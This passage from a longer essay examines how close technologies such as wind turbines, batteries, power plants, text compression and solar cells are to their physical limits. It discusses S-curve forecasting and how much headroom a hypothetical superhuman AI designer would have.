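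Large wind turbines already reach roughly 75 to 85% of the Betz limit, yet electricity from new onshore wind farms became 71% cheaper between 2010 and 2025. The cost of building a wind farm fell by 59%, to $976 per kilowatt. The capacity factor, a turbine's average output as a share of its maximum, rose from 27% to 36%, so each kilowatt of capacity now produces a third more electricity. Together these changes would cut the cost of a megawatt-hour by 69%, which is nearly all of the fall. A turbine can have a higher capacity factor without getting closer to the Betz limit, because a larger rotor lets the same generator reach full power in weaker wind, and a taller tower reaches faster wind. The average turbine installed in China in 2025 had a capacity of 7 megawatts and a rotor 200 metres across. European manufacturers have recently put less effort into larger models and more into building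 wind farms faster.

Battery costs have fallen even faster. A large grid battery cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, around 95% less than in 2010. In recent years lithium iron phosphate has rapidly displaced an older chemistry based on nickel, manganese and cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate stores less energy per kilogram, so by that measure the newer batteries are further from their theoretical limit. But they are cheaper and last longer, and their extra weight hardly matters because grid batteries stay in one place.

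### Efficient parts in an inefficient system

Losses multiply when energy passes through several devices in turn. Five steps that are each 85% efficient deliver only 44% of the energy that enters the first one. Cullen (2009), in *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, calculated such chains for the whole world, mostly from 2005 data. The chain for an average electric motor, including the pump or other machine it drives, has three steps:

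| Step | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Refining and delivering the fuel | 93% |
| Generating and delivering the electricity | 32% |
| Motor and machine | 56% |
| Whole chain | 17% |

It therefore takes about six units of fuel energy to deliver one unit of useful motion. Even a perfect motor and pump would raise the overall efficiency to only 30%, because of the losses before the electricity reaches the motor. Savings at the end of the chain multiply in the same way, so if wider pipes reduce the pump's work by one unit, they save about six units of fuel energy.

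Cullen measures efficiency by exergy, the most work that energy could do, because ordinary efficiency figures can leave out large losses. A good gas boiler turns about 95% of the fuel's energy into heat but preserves only about 6% of its exergy. If the room is at 20 °C and the air outside is at 0 °C, Carnot's formula gives 1 − 273/293, so at most 7% of that heat could become work. A typical heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. If a gas-fired power station with 55% efficiency supplies that electricity, each unit of gas provides about 1.65 units of heat before losses in the grid, compared with 0.95 from the boiler.

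By this measure, most of the world's devices are far from their limits. The table gives some of Cullen's results, with energy in exajoules (billions of billions of joules):

| Device | Efficiency of the whole chain | Energy used per year | Saving at the theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric heaters | 7% | 58 | 54 |
| Diesel engines | 20% | 58 | 47 |
| Electric motors | 17% | 55 | 46 |
| Wood and other biomass burners | 6% | 49 | 45 |
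| Lamps | 4% | 18 | 17 |
| Aircraft engines | 25% | 11 | 8 |
| All devices | 11% | 475 | 420 |

The least efficient devices do not always offer the largest savings. Lamps wasted a larger share of their energy than diesel engines, but diesel engines used three times as much energy and so offered larger savings.

### How much energy better designs could save

Cullen and Allwood (2010) concluded in *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices* that world energy demand could fall by almost 90% if every device worked at its theoretical limit. No real system could save that much, for the same reasons that no real engine reaches the Carnot limit.

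A second study covers what happens to energy after a device has converted it. A boiler converts energy, and the house it heats is what Cullen calls a passive system. The house holds the heat for a while and then loses it through the walls. In a car, the engine produces motion, and the passive system is the body and tyres, which lose that motion to air resistance and friction. The minimum energy a passive system needs is often zero, since a perfectly insulated house would need no heating, so a theoretical limit is of little use for these systems.

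Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011) found in *Reducing energy demand* that practical changes to buildings, factories and vehicles could save 73% of the energy the world uses. Better insulation and lighter vehicles are among the most important changes.

*Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* estimates a much lower saving for the United Kingdom, 25%, if conversion devices reached their technical limits. Two-thirds of that saving is in transport. The study concluded that, for most technologies, bringing ordinary devices up to the level of the best existing ones matters more than improving the best. Paoli's estimate that existing technology could save 15% supports this, since that is more than half of the 25%.

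The three estimates are compatible because they answer different questions:

| Study | What improves | How far | Energy counted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and Allwood | Conversion devices | To the theoretical limit | World, starting from fuel | Almost 90% |
| Cullen and colleagues | Passive systems | As far as is practical | World, starting from fuel | 73% |
| *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* | Conversion devices | To the technical limit | UK, as delivered to users | 25% |

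The gas boiler helps explain the difference between 90% and 25%. At 95% efficiency, it has almost no room to improve as a boiler, but in theory it wastes about 94% of the fuel's exergy. The British study also counts energy only after it reaches the user, so a better power station would not affect its result. And the world figures include many open fires and simple stoves, which are much less efficient than British boilers.

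The savings from devices and passive systems cannot be added, because each reduces the energy left for the other to save. If conversion devices used 11% as much energy and passive systems needed 27% as much, the world would use 0.11 × 0.27, or 3%, of its present energy. With the more realistic 25% saving from devices, it would use 0.75 × 0.27, or about 20%, assuming the British figure applied worldwide.

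Replacing one type of device with another can save more energy than perfecting the old type. Eyre (2021), in *From using heat to using work*, estimated that the energy delivered to users worldwide could fall by up to 40% if renewable electricity replaced fuels. Electric motors would replace combustion engines, heat pumps would replace boilers, and hydrogen made with electricity would be used where direct electric power is impractical. Eyre assumed that insulation and vehicle shapes would stay the same, so improving them would save additional energy.

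*Energy demand reduction options for meeting national zero emission targets* considers all these options together and gives a more practical estimate. It found that the United Kingdom could use 52% less energy in 2050 than in 2020 without reducing its citizens' quality of life. Actual savings may be smaller than any of these estimates, because people often use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Cullen notes that economists have known of this effect since the nineteenth century, when using coal more efficiently led people to consume more of it.

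### Arithmetic coding and the entropy limit

A compression program makes a file smaller by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. Shannon's 1948 paper, which set the limit for error-correcting codes, also set one for compression. If each symbol i occurs with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, no method can use fewer bits per symbol on average than the entropy:

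−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For four symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits.

Arithmetic coding gets very close to this limit. It starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual symbol's part, divides that among the possible second symbols, and so on. A message with probability p gets a range of width p, and any number inside that range identifies the message. Writing that number takes about −log₂ p bits, so a message with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits. *Information Capacity* (2025) gives the exact length, which is never more than two bits above −log₂ p, even for a very long message. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds a little more.

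Careless rounding of probabilities can make compressed text much larger. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) uses a language model that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 49,152. Common coding software divides the probability range into only 65,536 steps and must give each token at least one. That leaves only a quarter of the steps to reflect the model's probabilities and wastes about 2 bits per token. With 16.8 million steps, the waste fell to 0.004 bits per token, or about 0.1% of the compressed size if a token averages four characters.

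### Better predictions

A perfect coder cannot make up for poor predictions. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/1,000, the word takes about 10 bits, but a better model that gives it 1/4 needs only 2. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that with arithmetic coding, the compressed size depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. To predict well, a model needs to know something about language and the world. In *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the programmer Matt Mahoney gives the example that "recognize speech" is much more probable than the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach".

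Mahoney's benchmark ranks programs by how well they compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. To prevent cheating, it adds the size of the decompression program, which could otherwise contain the text itself. The table compares some of these results with two language models that researchers trained beforehand:

| Program | Bits per byte of text | Compressed text (MB) | Program or model (MB) | Total (MB) |
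|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.58 | 322.6 | 0.04 | 322.6 |
| xz | 1.58 | 197.3 | 0.04 | 197.4 |
| cmix | 0.86 | 108.0 | 0.3 | 108.2 |
| nncp | 0.85 | 106.6 | 0.6 | 107.3 |
| ts_zip | 1.08 | 135.4 | 169 | 304 |
| Chinchilla | 0.66 | 83 | 140,000 | 140,083 |

The widely used programs gzip and xz compress files mainly by finding repeated strings of characters. The program cmix combines the predictions of more than 2,000 small models, while nncp trains a neural network of the type used in language models as it compresses the file. The decompression program repeats the training, so the compressed file does not have to include the network.

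Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compresses the text best but takes up 140 gigabytes. It saves about 24 megabytes per gigabyte of text compared with nncp, so it would have to compress about 5,800 gigabytes of similar text before the savings exceeded its size. The smaller *ts_zip* compresses the text much better than xz, but its total is larger than xz's once the model is counted. Tacconelli's system, published in February 2026, uses about 500 megabytes of model data to compress the first 100 megabytes of the same text to 11.7 megabytes, compared with 36.4 for gzip. It would have to compress about 2 gigabytes of text before its savings over gzip matched the size of the model data.

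Whether to count the model's size depends on the purpose. Someone who sends a single file to a person without the model has to send the model along with the compressed text. If both people already have the model, only the compressed text matters. But a model trained on the text may have memorized it, and the training data of models trained on web pages probably includes much of Wikipedia. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting size prevents this kind of cheating but also excludes the large models that predict best. By its calculation, a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its extra size. The essay proposes testing models on changes that Wikipedia's editors have not yet made.

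Progress is slow when the rules limit both size and computing power. The Hutter Prize rewards better compression of the same Wikipedia text on an ordinary processor with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. According to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record fell 5%, from 116.7 megabytes in 2019 to 110.8 in September 2024.

The limit on compressing English text is unknown because it depends on the text's true probabilities, which nobody knows. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* cites Shannon's 1950 estimate of about 1 bit per character. The best programs have compressed the benchmark's Wikipedia text to below that figure, but the comparison is rough because the file also contains formatting codes, which can be easier to predict than prose.

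Better compression also takes far more time. In Mahoney's tests, gzip compressed the billion bytes in under two minutes, while nncp took 2.8 days, and about as long again to restore them. A compressor like nncp also needs plenty of text to learn from. On the 152 kilobytes of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, nncp did worse than gzip, while Tacconelli's system, which had been trained beforehand, needed only 0.92 bits per byte. Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that a language model could be less than half as effective on unstructured English data as on plain English. They concluded that such models are still too slow and use too much computing power for everyday compression.

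## Why progress slows near a ceiling

A technology's performance often follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again. Progress slows near a ceiling because few of the remaining ideas are better than the best existing design. In a simple model of random search, each halving of the gap to the ceiling takes twice as many trials as the one before. But many real technologies improve in irregular steps, and a curve can flatten far below any physical limit.

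### The S-curve

In 1986 the management consultant Richard Foster argued in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* that a technology's performance follows an S-curve when plotted against the effort spent improving it. Early effort goes mostly into learning and failed experiments. Once researchers solve the first problems, the same effort brings large gains, which shrink as the technology approaches its limits.

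The most common equation for such a curve is the logistic one. If P is performance, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start, then

growth per year = r × P × (1 − P/K)

In the logistic model, performance P grows at a rate of rP(1 − P/L), where L is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. While P is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Near the ceiling, the bracket is close to zero and growth almost stops. If r is 20% a year, a technology at 1% of its ceiling gains about 0.2 percentage points a year. The gain peaks at 5 points a year when the technology reaches 50% of its ceiling, and falls back to about 0.2 points at 99%.

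*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies the same equation to the spread of power sources. Adoption has an obvious ceiling, because no source can supply more than 100% of electricity. The ceiling for performance has to be derived from physics or estimated from the data, and estimates from the data are often unreliable.

### Thirteen years of power-plant records

Efficiency records for combined-cycle power plants make a good test, because physics gives a ceiling of about 77% for them:

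| Record plant | Efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Irsching, Germany, May 2011 | 60.75% | Net |
| Bouchain, France, April 2016 | 62.22% | Net |
| Nishi-Nagoya, Japan, 2018 | 63.08% | Gross |
| Keadby 2, England, May 2024 | 64.18% | Unclear |

The record rose by 3.43 points in 13 years, about a quarter of a point a year. The apparent slowdown, from roughly 0.45 points a year between 2016 and 2018 to 0.18 since then, may come from comparing two different measures. GE Vernova, which made the turbines at Bouchain and Nishi-Nagoya, gives a net figure for Bouchain and a gross one for Nishi-Nagoya. A gross figure includes the electricity that the plant uses for its own pumps and fans. If Nishi-Nagoya uses 1.4% of its output this way, its net efficiency is 62.2%, the same as Bouchain's.

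Without the 2018 plant, the record efficiency rose by 0.30 percentage points a year up to 2016 and by 0.24 afterwards. Even that small slowdown is uncertain. If Keadby 2's figure is also gross, and the plant uses the same 1.4% of its output itself, the record has risen by only 0.13 points a year since 2016. But the Siemens plant that Kail studied in 1998 was 58.5% efficient, so the record rose more slowly in the 13 years before 2011 than in the 13 years after.

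Logistic curves with very different ceilings fit these records about equally well. The table shows curves drawn through the 2011 and 2024 figures, with a straight line for comparison:

| Assumed ceiling | Efficiency in 2016 on the curve | Forecast for 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| 70% | 62.2% | 66.4% |
| 77% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| None (straight line) | 62.1% | 67.6% |

The figure for 2016 was 62.22%. The 70% curve fits best, but the others miss by less than 0.3 points, which is smaller than the likely difference between a net and a gross figure. We therefore can't tell from the records whether the practical ceiling is 2 or 13 points away.

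Plotting Foster's curve also requires data on effort, the horizontal axis, which companies rarely publish. Siemens is a partial exception. According to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant*, more than 750 employees worked on its 2011 prototype, and the company spent over €500 million developing, building and running it. The prototype was 2.25 percentage points more efficient than its predecessor. If later points cost more, efficiency plotted against effort would flatten even while it rose steadily over time. GE said in 2016 that raising efficiency by 1% normally takes ten years of development, but the record has risen faster than that.

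### The best of n random designs

Random search gives one reason why progress should slow. Suppose engineers try designs at random, and each design gets a score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the ceiling. After n trials, the n scores divide the range into n + 1 intervals. These have the same average length, 1/(n + 1), so the best score is on average that far below the ceiling:

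average best score = n/(n + 1)

After nine trials, the best score averages 0.90. Halving the remaining gap to the ceiling takes 19 trials in total, and halving it again takes 39. Each improvement still removes about half of the gap on average, but improvements become rarer because the chance that the next design is better equals the gap. At a score of 0.90, one trial in ten brings an improvement, and at 0.99 only one in a hundred does.

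This slowdown is more severe than the logistic curve's. Near the ceiling, a logistic curve halves the gap at regular intervals, about every three and a half years if r is 20%. Random searchers could match that pace only by doubling their trials per year each time the gap halves.

The model also shows what speed can achieve. Suppose one designer doubles the number of trials made so far, and another works a thousand times faster over the same period:

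| Trials so far | Best score so far | Ordinary designer | Designer 1,000 times faster | Fast designer's gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.999 | 2.0 times |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.9999 | 1.11 times |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99999 | 1.01 times |

The fast designer shrinks the gap by a factor of 500 to 1,000 in every row. This doubles the output of a design that starts far from the ceiling, but adds only 1% to one that starts at 0.99, and the ordinary designer would have found half of that gain. The last row matters more if the gap is waste that someone has to pay for or remove as heat.

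Random search explains only the upper part of the S-curve, because its largest gains come first. Progress plotted against time can still start slowly if few people work on a technology in its early years.

The result also requires a ceiling. Jones (2022) studied an economy in which new ideas combine old ones and have no maximum quality, although very good ideas are extremely rare. For a typical distribution of this kind, the quality of the best of n ideas grows only with the logarithm of n. But 20 ingredients can form about a million combinations and 40 can form about a trillion, so doubling the ingredients doubles that logarithm. Jones showed that the economy can then grow exponentially. With a fixed ceiling, the same growth in combinations would only close the gap faster.

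### Linked components

Manufacturing costs often fall with experience according to a power law, which means that each doubling of total output cuts them by the same percentage. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explains this pattern as the result of random search among a fixed set of possibilities. The theory also accounts for irregular improvements and for the point at which costs stop falling.

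Muth's model treats a technology as a single component. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) divides it into many, and changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it. A new turbine blade, for example, may need different cooling. In the model, engineers pick a component at random, draw new costs for it and its dependents, and keep the change only if their total cost falls.

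Linked components are much harder to improve. Suppose each component's new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and each now costs a tenth of that maximum. A component on its own improves in one trial out of 10. Three linked components improve only if their three new costs add up to less than 0.3, which happens with probability

0.3³ / (3 × 2 × 1) = 0.0045

or once in about 220 trials. In the long run, if each change affects d components, costs fall in proportion to the number of trials raised to the power −1/d:

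| Components affected by each change | Cost after doubling the trials | Trials needed to halve the cost | Cost reduction from 1,000 times as many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times | 32-fold |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times | 10-fold |
| 4 | 84% | 16 times | 5.6-fold |

Real costs typically fall to about 80% of their previous level with each doubling of output, close to the row for three components. If such a technology behaves like the model, a thousandfold increase in trials cuts its cost tenfold. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a large machine made of independent modules can improve faster than a small one in which every component affects every other.

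McNerney and colleagues also found that a few components linked to many others can slow the improvement of a whole technology. The other components improve until these bottlenecks account for most of the cost. Changes to the bottlenecks rarely succeed, but when one does, the total cost drops sharply. In their simulations, such designs improved in sudden steps separated by long waits, while designs with evenly spread links improved steadily.

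*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Engineers can use a scientific discovery to rule out some designs or to find a new set of designs to search. A designer with better theory could therefore need far fewer trials than the table suggests, though the ceiling would not change.

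### S-curves or steps?

The history of computer disk drives only partly supports the S-curve. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, Clayton Christensen (1992) found that individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got far more performance than their rivals from the same kind of component. Christensen suggested that companies could cause the flattening themselves by expecting an old technology to stall and moving their engineers to a new one.

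Broader comparisons found steps. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets, and most of the paths looked like irregular staircases instead of a single S. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this into a forecasting contest. They took 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, printers and monitors, and tried to predict each one's last five years from its earlier record. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better:

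| Forecasting method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Steps with waits between them | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
| Exponential growth (Moore's law) | 0.45 |

The logistic curve's median error was slightly worse than that of assuming no change. The median favors the no-change assumption, though, because many technologies stand still for five years and the few that improve sharply hardly affect it. When the researchers added information such as the number of competing technologies, the step model's error fell to 0.13 and the logistic curve's rose to 0.31. The logistic curve was still the best method for 5 of the 25 technologies.

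M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for sudden jumps in performance in distributors' records of 1.74 million electronic components. They followed 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted an advance whenever the leading products improved by more than about 26% between one year of data and the next. Of these bursts of progress, 78% lasted a single year. On average, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement over three years.

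These figures probably exaggerate how uneven progress is. The three-year periods all begin with a large advance, so the first year is bound to look important. The count of bursts also leaves out any capability that improves by 10% every year. Progress that comes in steps can still follow a slowing trend. In McNerney's model, a technology can improve in steps while its average cost follows a smooth power law.

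### Why a flat curve does not identify a limit

Progress can flatten because people have stopped trying, as Christensen's disk-drive companies did, or because one design has little room left to improve, as with incandescent bulbs. By the estimates of Sood and colleagues, the bulbs improved by about 12% once every 20 years, yet they reached only about 15 lumens per watt, a twenty-eighth of the limit for white light. LEDs then started a new curve, with steps of about 40% every three and a half years. Similarly, hollow-core fibre overtook silica fibre, which had barely improved for decades, and tandem solar cells have passed the limit for a single junction.

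*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models this history as a series of logistic curves, in which a scientific breakthrough restarts growth after each bottleneck. Such a model can describe the past well, but it cannot predict future breakthroughs.

Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, names the logistic and Gompertz curves as the two most used. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and a Gompertz curve at 37%. If progress was fastest when performance stood at 10, the ceiling would be 20 on a logistic curve and 27 on a Gompertz curve.

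Estimates of the ceiling become precise only when most of the growth is over. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic curve to the total oil the United States has produced by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve and determine the ceiling to within 2.8%. But the curve leaves out newer methods such as hydraulic fracturing, which have lifted American oil output above its earlier peak. The forecast may therefore be right about traditional methods but misleading about how much oil the country will produce overall.

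M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether more information about products would improve forecasts. For 204 capabilities, they added 20 indicators to the record of past advances, including competition between manufacturers and how far ordinary products trailed the leaders. The forecasts did not improve. They think prices, sales and the cost to customers of switching might be more useful, but their data did not include these.

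Artificial intelligence has no known ceiling, so researchers can only estimate one by fitting a curve to the data. The research group METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes. METR concluded in 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

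Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two results were not directly comparable and that the data could not rule out either kind of growth.

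Researchers have proposed that AI progress combines two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers added in 2024. They also proved that multiplying several such curves, each starting as the last one slows, gives roughly exponential growth until the final curve levels off.

The single S-curve for AI time horizons put the ceiling too low. It implied a limit of less than four hours, because a logistic curve levels off at twice the height of its steepest point and the best time horizon in June 2025 was under two hours. By late 2026, AI agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

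## What the limits leave for a superhuman designer

A superhuman designer is a hypothetical AI system that designs better than any human team. On some measures, such as the efficiency of large electric motors, it could not improve much on existing technology, which is already close to the physical limit. Some writers argue that such limits would restrain a superhuman designer more generally. This is much less convincing for technology as a whole, because many limits apply to only one design and some important technologies are still far from their limits. An AI system could also gain an advantage without improving on the best designs, by reaching them sooner or building them faster.

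### The headroom argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Many important designs are already close to their theoretical limits.
2. No intelligence can pass a theoretical limit.
3. A superhuman designer could therefore improve those designs only slightly.
4. Its technical advantage over people would therefore be small.

Grace lists limited room for improvement among the possible gaps in the case for AI risk, and describes three kinds of task where it applies. In some, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, as in noughts and crosses or getting energy from fuel. In others, such as designing forks, existing designs already provide most of the possible value. Others, such as long-range weather forecasting, are so hard that better performance soon becomes unattainable.

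A good gas boiler turns nearly all of its fuel's energy into useful heat, but even the most efficient combined-cycle plant on record turns only 64% of its fuel's energy into electricity.

Grace also describes tasks with plenty of headroom, including contests, where a small edge can decide the result, and work limited by how fast someone can think. She also includes tasks whose best possible performance is far above anything achieved so far, and tasks that people do by clumsy methods, such as mental arithmetic. She guesses that headroom is large overall.

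An AI system's energy technology would probably resemble something people had already considered, even if they had never made it work, because people already understand the physics of energy well. The system would have to collect and transmit energy, as people do, and the Carnot limit would apply to its heat engines. To design a fusion power plant, for example, it would probably start from known ways of confining hot plasma, run imperfect simulations of them and learn from experiments.

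Hollow-core fibre fits this prediction, since researchers made the first one in 1999, long before any lost less light than solid silica fibre. But a familiar idea can still bring a large improvement. The best hollow-core fibre's loss in decibels per kilometre is now less than a quarter of that of the best solid silica fibre.

### Fifteen technologies and their limits

The table compares the best existing designs with their limits. Where a lower value is better, the gain factor is the current value divided by the limit. The figure for metals comes from *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (Binder, 2026), which compares the energy industry uses to make materials with the thermodynamic minimum.

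| Measure | Present best | Limit | Gain factor | Limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to sort a million items | 18.60 million | 18.49 million | 1.006 | Design (comparison sorts) |
| Efficiency of a large motor | 99.13% | 100% | 1.009 | Task |
| Signal power for a very long code | 0.04 dB above the minimum | 0 dB | 1.009 | Task |
| Efficiency of a silicon solar cell | 28.29% | 29.4% | 1.04 | Design (silicon cells) |
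| Loss in silica fibre (dB/km) | 0.140 | 0.130 | 1.07 | Design (silica fibres) |
| Rocket exhaust speed (km/s) | 4.6 | 5.2 | 1.13 | Design (chemical rockets) |
| Power coefficient of a wind turbine | 0.50 | 0.593 | 1.19 | Task |
| Efficiency of a combined-cycle plant | 64.2% | 77% | 1.20 | Design (heat engines) |
| Lumens per watt of a white LED | 303 | 414 | 1.4 | Task |
| Energy to make iron or aluminium | About twice the minimum | Thermodynamic minimum | 2 | Task |
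| Efficiency of any solar cell | 47.6% | 93.3% | 2.0 | Task |
| Battery energy (watt-hours per kg) | 280 | 2,570 | 9 | Design (lithium–sulphur cells) |
| Strength of a material (gigapascals) | 8 | 130 | 16 | Design (graphene) |
| Energy to capture carbon dioxide (kWh per tonne) | 2,000 | 120 | 17 | Task |
| 8-bit operations per joule | 7 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 million | Design (chips that erase bits) |

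Nine of the gain factors are 1.4 or less, so many designs are close to their limits. But five of those nine limits each apply to only one kind of design, and engineers have passed four of them with other designs: radix sort, tandem solar cells, hollow-core fibre and ion engines. Even the best fuel cell has not yet reached the fifth, the 77% limit for a combined-cycle plant.

The argument is strongest for motors, long codes, wind turbines and LED lamps, because their limits hold for every design under the stated conditions, such as steady wind for the turbine and natural colours for the lamp. No designer could raise the output of the best large motor by more than 0.9%, or the output of the best wind turbines by more than about 19% with the same rotor and wind.

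Willems (2025) claims in *Beyond the Plateau* that many technologies are now on the flat part of their S-curves. This also supports the first step of the argument, but it is weaker evidence than a known limit, because a flat curve may show only that one design has little room left to improve, as with silica fibre.

### Whether the cases are typical

The table can include only technologies for which somebody has worked out a limit, so nine out of 15 is not an estimate of how much of all technology is close to its limits. A limit is easiest to work out when one number measures performance and the physics or mathematics is simple, as with motors and codes. Nobody has a comparable limit for a medicine, a robot or a car factory. A published limit also gives researchers a target, so the technologies that have one may be unusually close to it.

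Batteries, chips and carbon capture are at the far end of the table because they are far from their theoretical limits, but some of those limits are probably loose, so the table may overstate how much these technologies can improve. Chips could improve by a factor of 4.3 million before reaching Landauer's limit, but the present kind of transistor may allow a factor of only about 200.

Broader surveys avoid some of this bias. Binder compared 123 materials from an engineering database and found that industry makes bulk materials fairly efficiently, and that the ratios for iron and aluminium have barely changed in decades. Other materials are much further from the minimum for practical reasons. Making a tonne of copper requires digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock, and every attempt to replace the energy-intensive process for titanium has failed.

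Cullen's survey covers nearly all of the world's energy devices, so the sample isn't skewed toward those closest to their limits. Their average efficiency was 11%, and raising it to 100% would be a gain of about nine times. No real system could gain that much, but the figure makes it hard to argue that technology in general is close to its theoretical limits.

### Limits that a designer can avoid

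No intelligence can pass a theoretical limit on a task, but it may be able to pass a limit on a particular design by choosing a different design. Conjectured limits can also be wrong, as one for 3SUM was.

The writer Ramez Naam made a mathematical version of the argument. He argued that AI would improve slowly because many useful problems, such as simulating molecules, get harder much faster than they get larger. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those makers. That is about 70% of the system's own level, so progress would stall.

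Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that the system could copy itself, which gives 100%. The essay's main reply is that results about difficulty usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, while engineers can often use an approximate answer or exploit some regularity in the cases they actually meet. For example, finding the exact shortest route through a set of cities can take an enormous amount of computation, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest.

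This example shows that a hard problem can have a very good practical solution, and also that a superhuman designer could improve that route by less than 0.05%.

Gwern adds that two designers facing the same growth in difficulty can still differ greatly, because one may have faster programs or more computers. How much this helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more computing power handles a problem 1,000 times larger. If the work doubles with each added item, the same increase handles only 20 more items.

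A designer can also change the problem. In Gwern's example, a warehouse robot does not need to see as well as a person if someone paints lines on the floor for it to follow. Chipmakers did something similar when they reshaped their masks to compensate for diffraction.

*The Power of Intelligence*, by Heninger and Johnson, discusses chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and better measurements help only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days.

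That does limit prediction, but much of engineering depends on control instead. One reader of the essay replied that people prepare for whatever weather comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where it is easiest to control. The AI controller at LIGO keeps a mirror aligned by continually correcting it, without having to predict how the ground will shake.

### What an improvement is worth

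Even if most designs had little room for improvement, an AI system's advantage could still be large. Defenders of the case for AI risk reply that the system needs room for improvement in only some important tasks. Chip design is an obvious candidate. If chips became 200 times as energy-efficient, the same power supply could run about 200 times as much AI.

Small improvements can also matter more than their size suggests. Gwern notes that a shipping company that cut the last 1 or 2% from its costs would have a major advantage, because shipping profit margins are only a few per cent. But a fixed limit caps the total gain, so the best silicon cell can improve by only another 4% in all.

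That single gain can still compound if it speeds up growth. Suppose an economy doubles every year, and its growth is limited only by how much energy its solar panels supply to build more panels. If each panel produced 4% more energy, the economy would grow 4% faster. After ten years it would be 1.32 times as large as it would have been with the old panels.

A far larger gain could come from shortening energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. Present designs are not close to a limit on this measure. Large installations of silicon panels take about a year. Binder worked out a system for an economy with abundant robot labour and estimated that it could pay back its energy in about ten days, even with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

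Binder's solar panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. It would last one year, compared with about 25 for today's panels, because a rapidly growing economy needs panels only until they have supplied the energy to make their replacements. Binder assumes an efficiency of 25%, slightly below the best silicon module. The payback time falls by a factor of about 35, mainly because the system uses so little material.

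The ten-day payback time assumes today's methods of making materials. If making every material took only its thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall to about three days. A designer could therefore gain much more by using less material than by making each kilogram more efficiently.

Researchers have not yet shown that every part of the system can last. The perovskite film must survive a year outdoors, but perovskites still degrade in use, and the battery's catalyst has been tested for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run short at about 100 terawatts, between five and six times the 18 terawatts in Binder's smallest case. Counting the factories and the delays in building them, Binder estimates that this energy system could double in 16 days at best.

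The forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), praised his work but thought the analyses showed that such rapid growth was possible and very little about how likely it was.

### Minds and their limits

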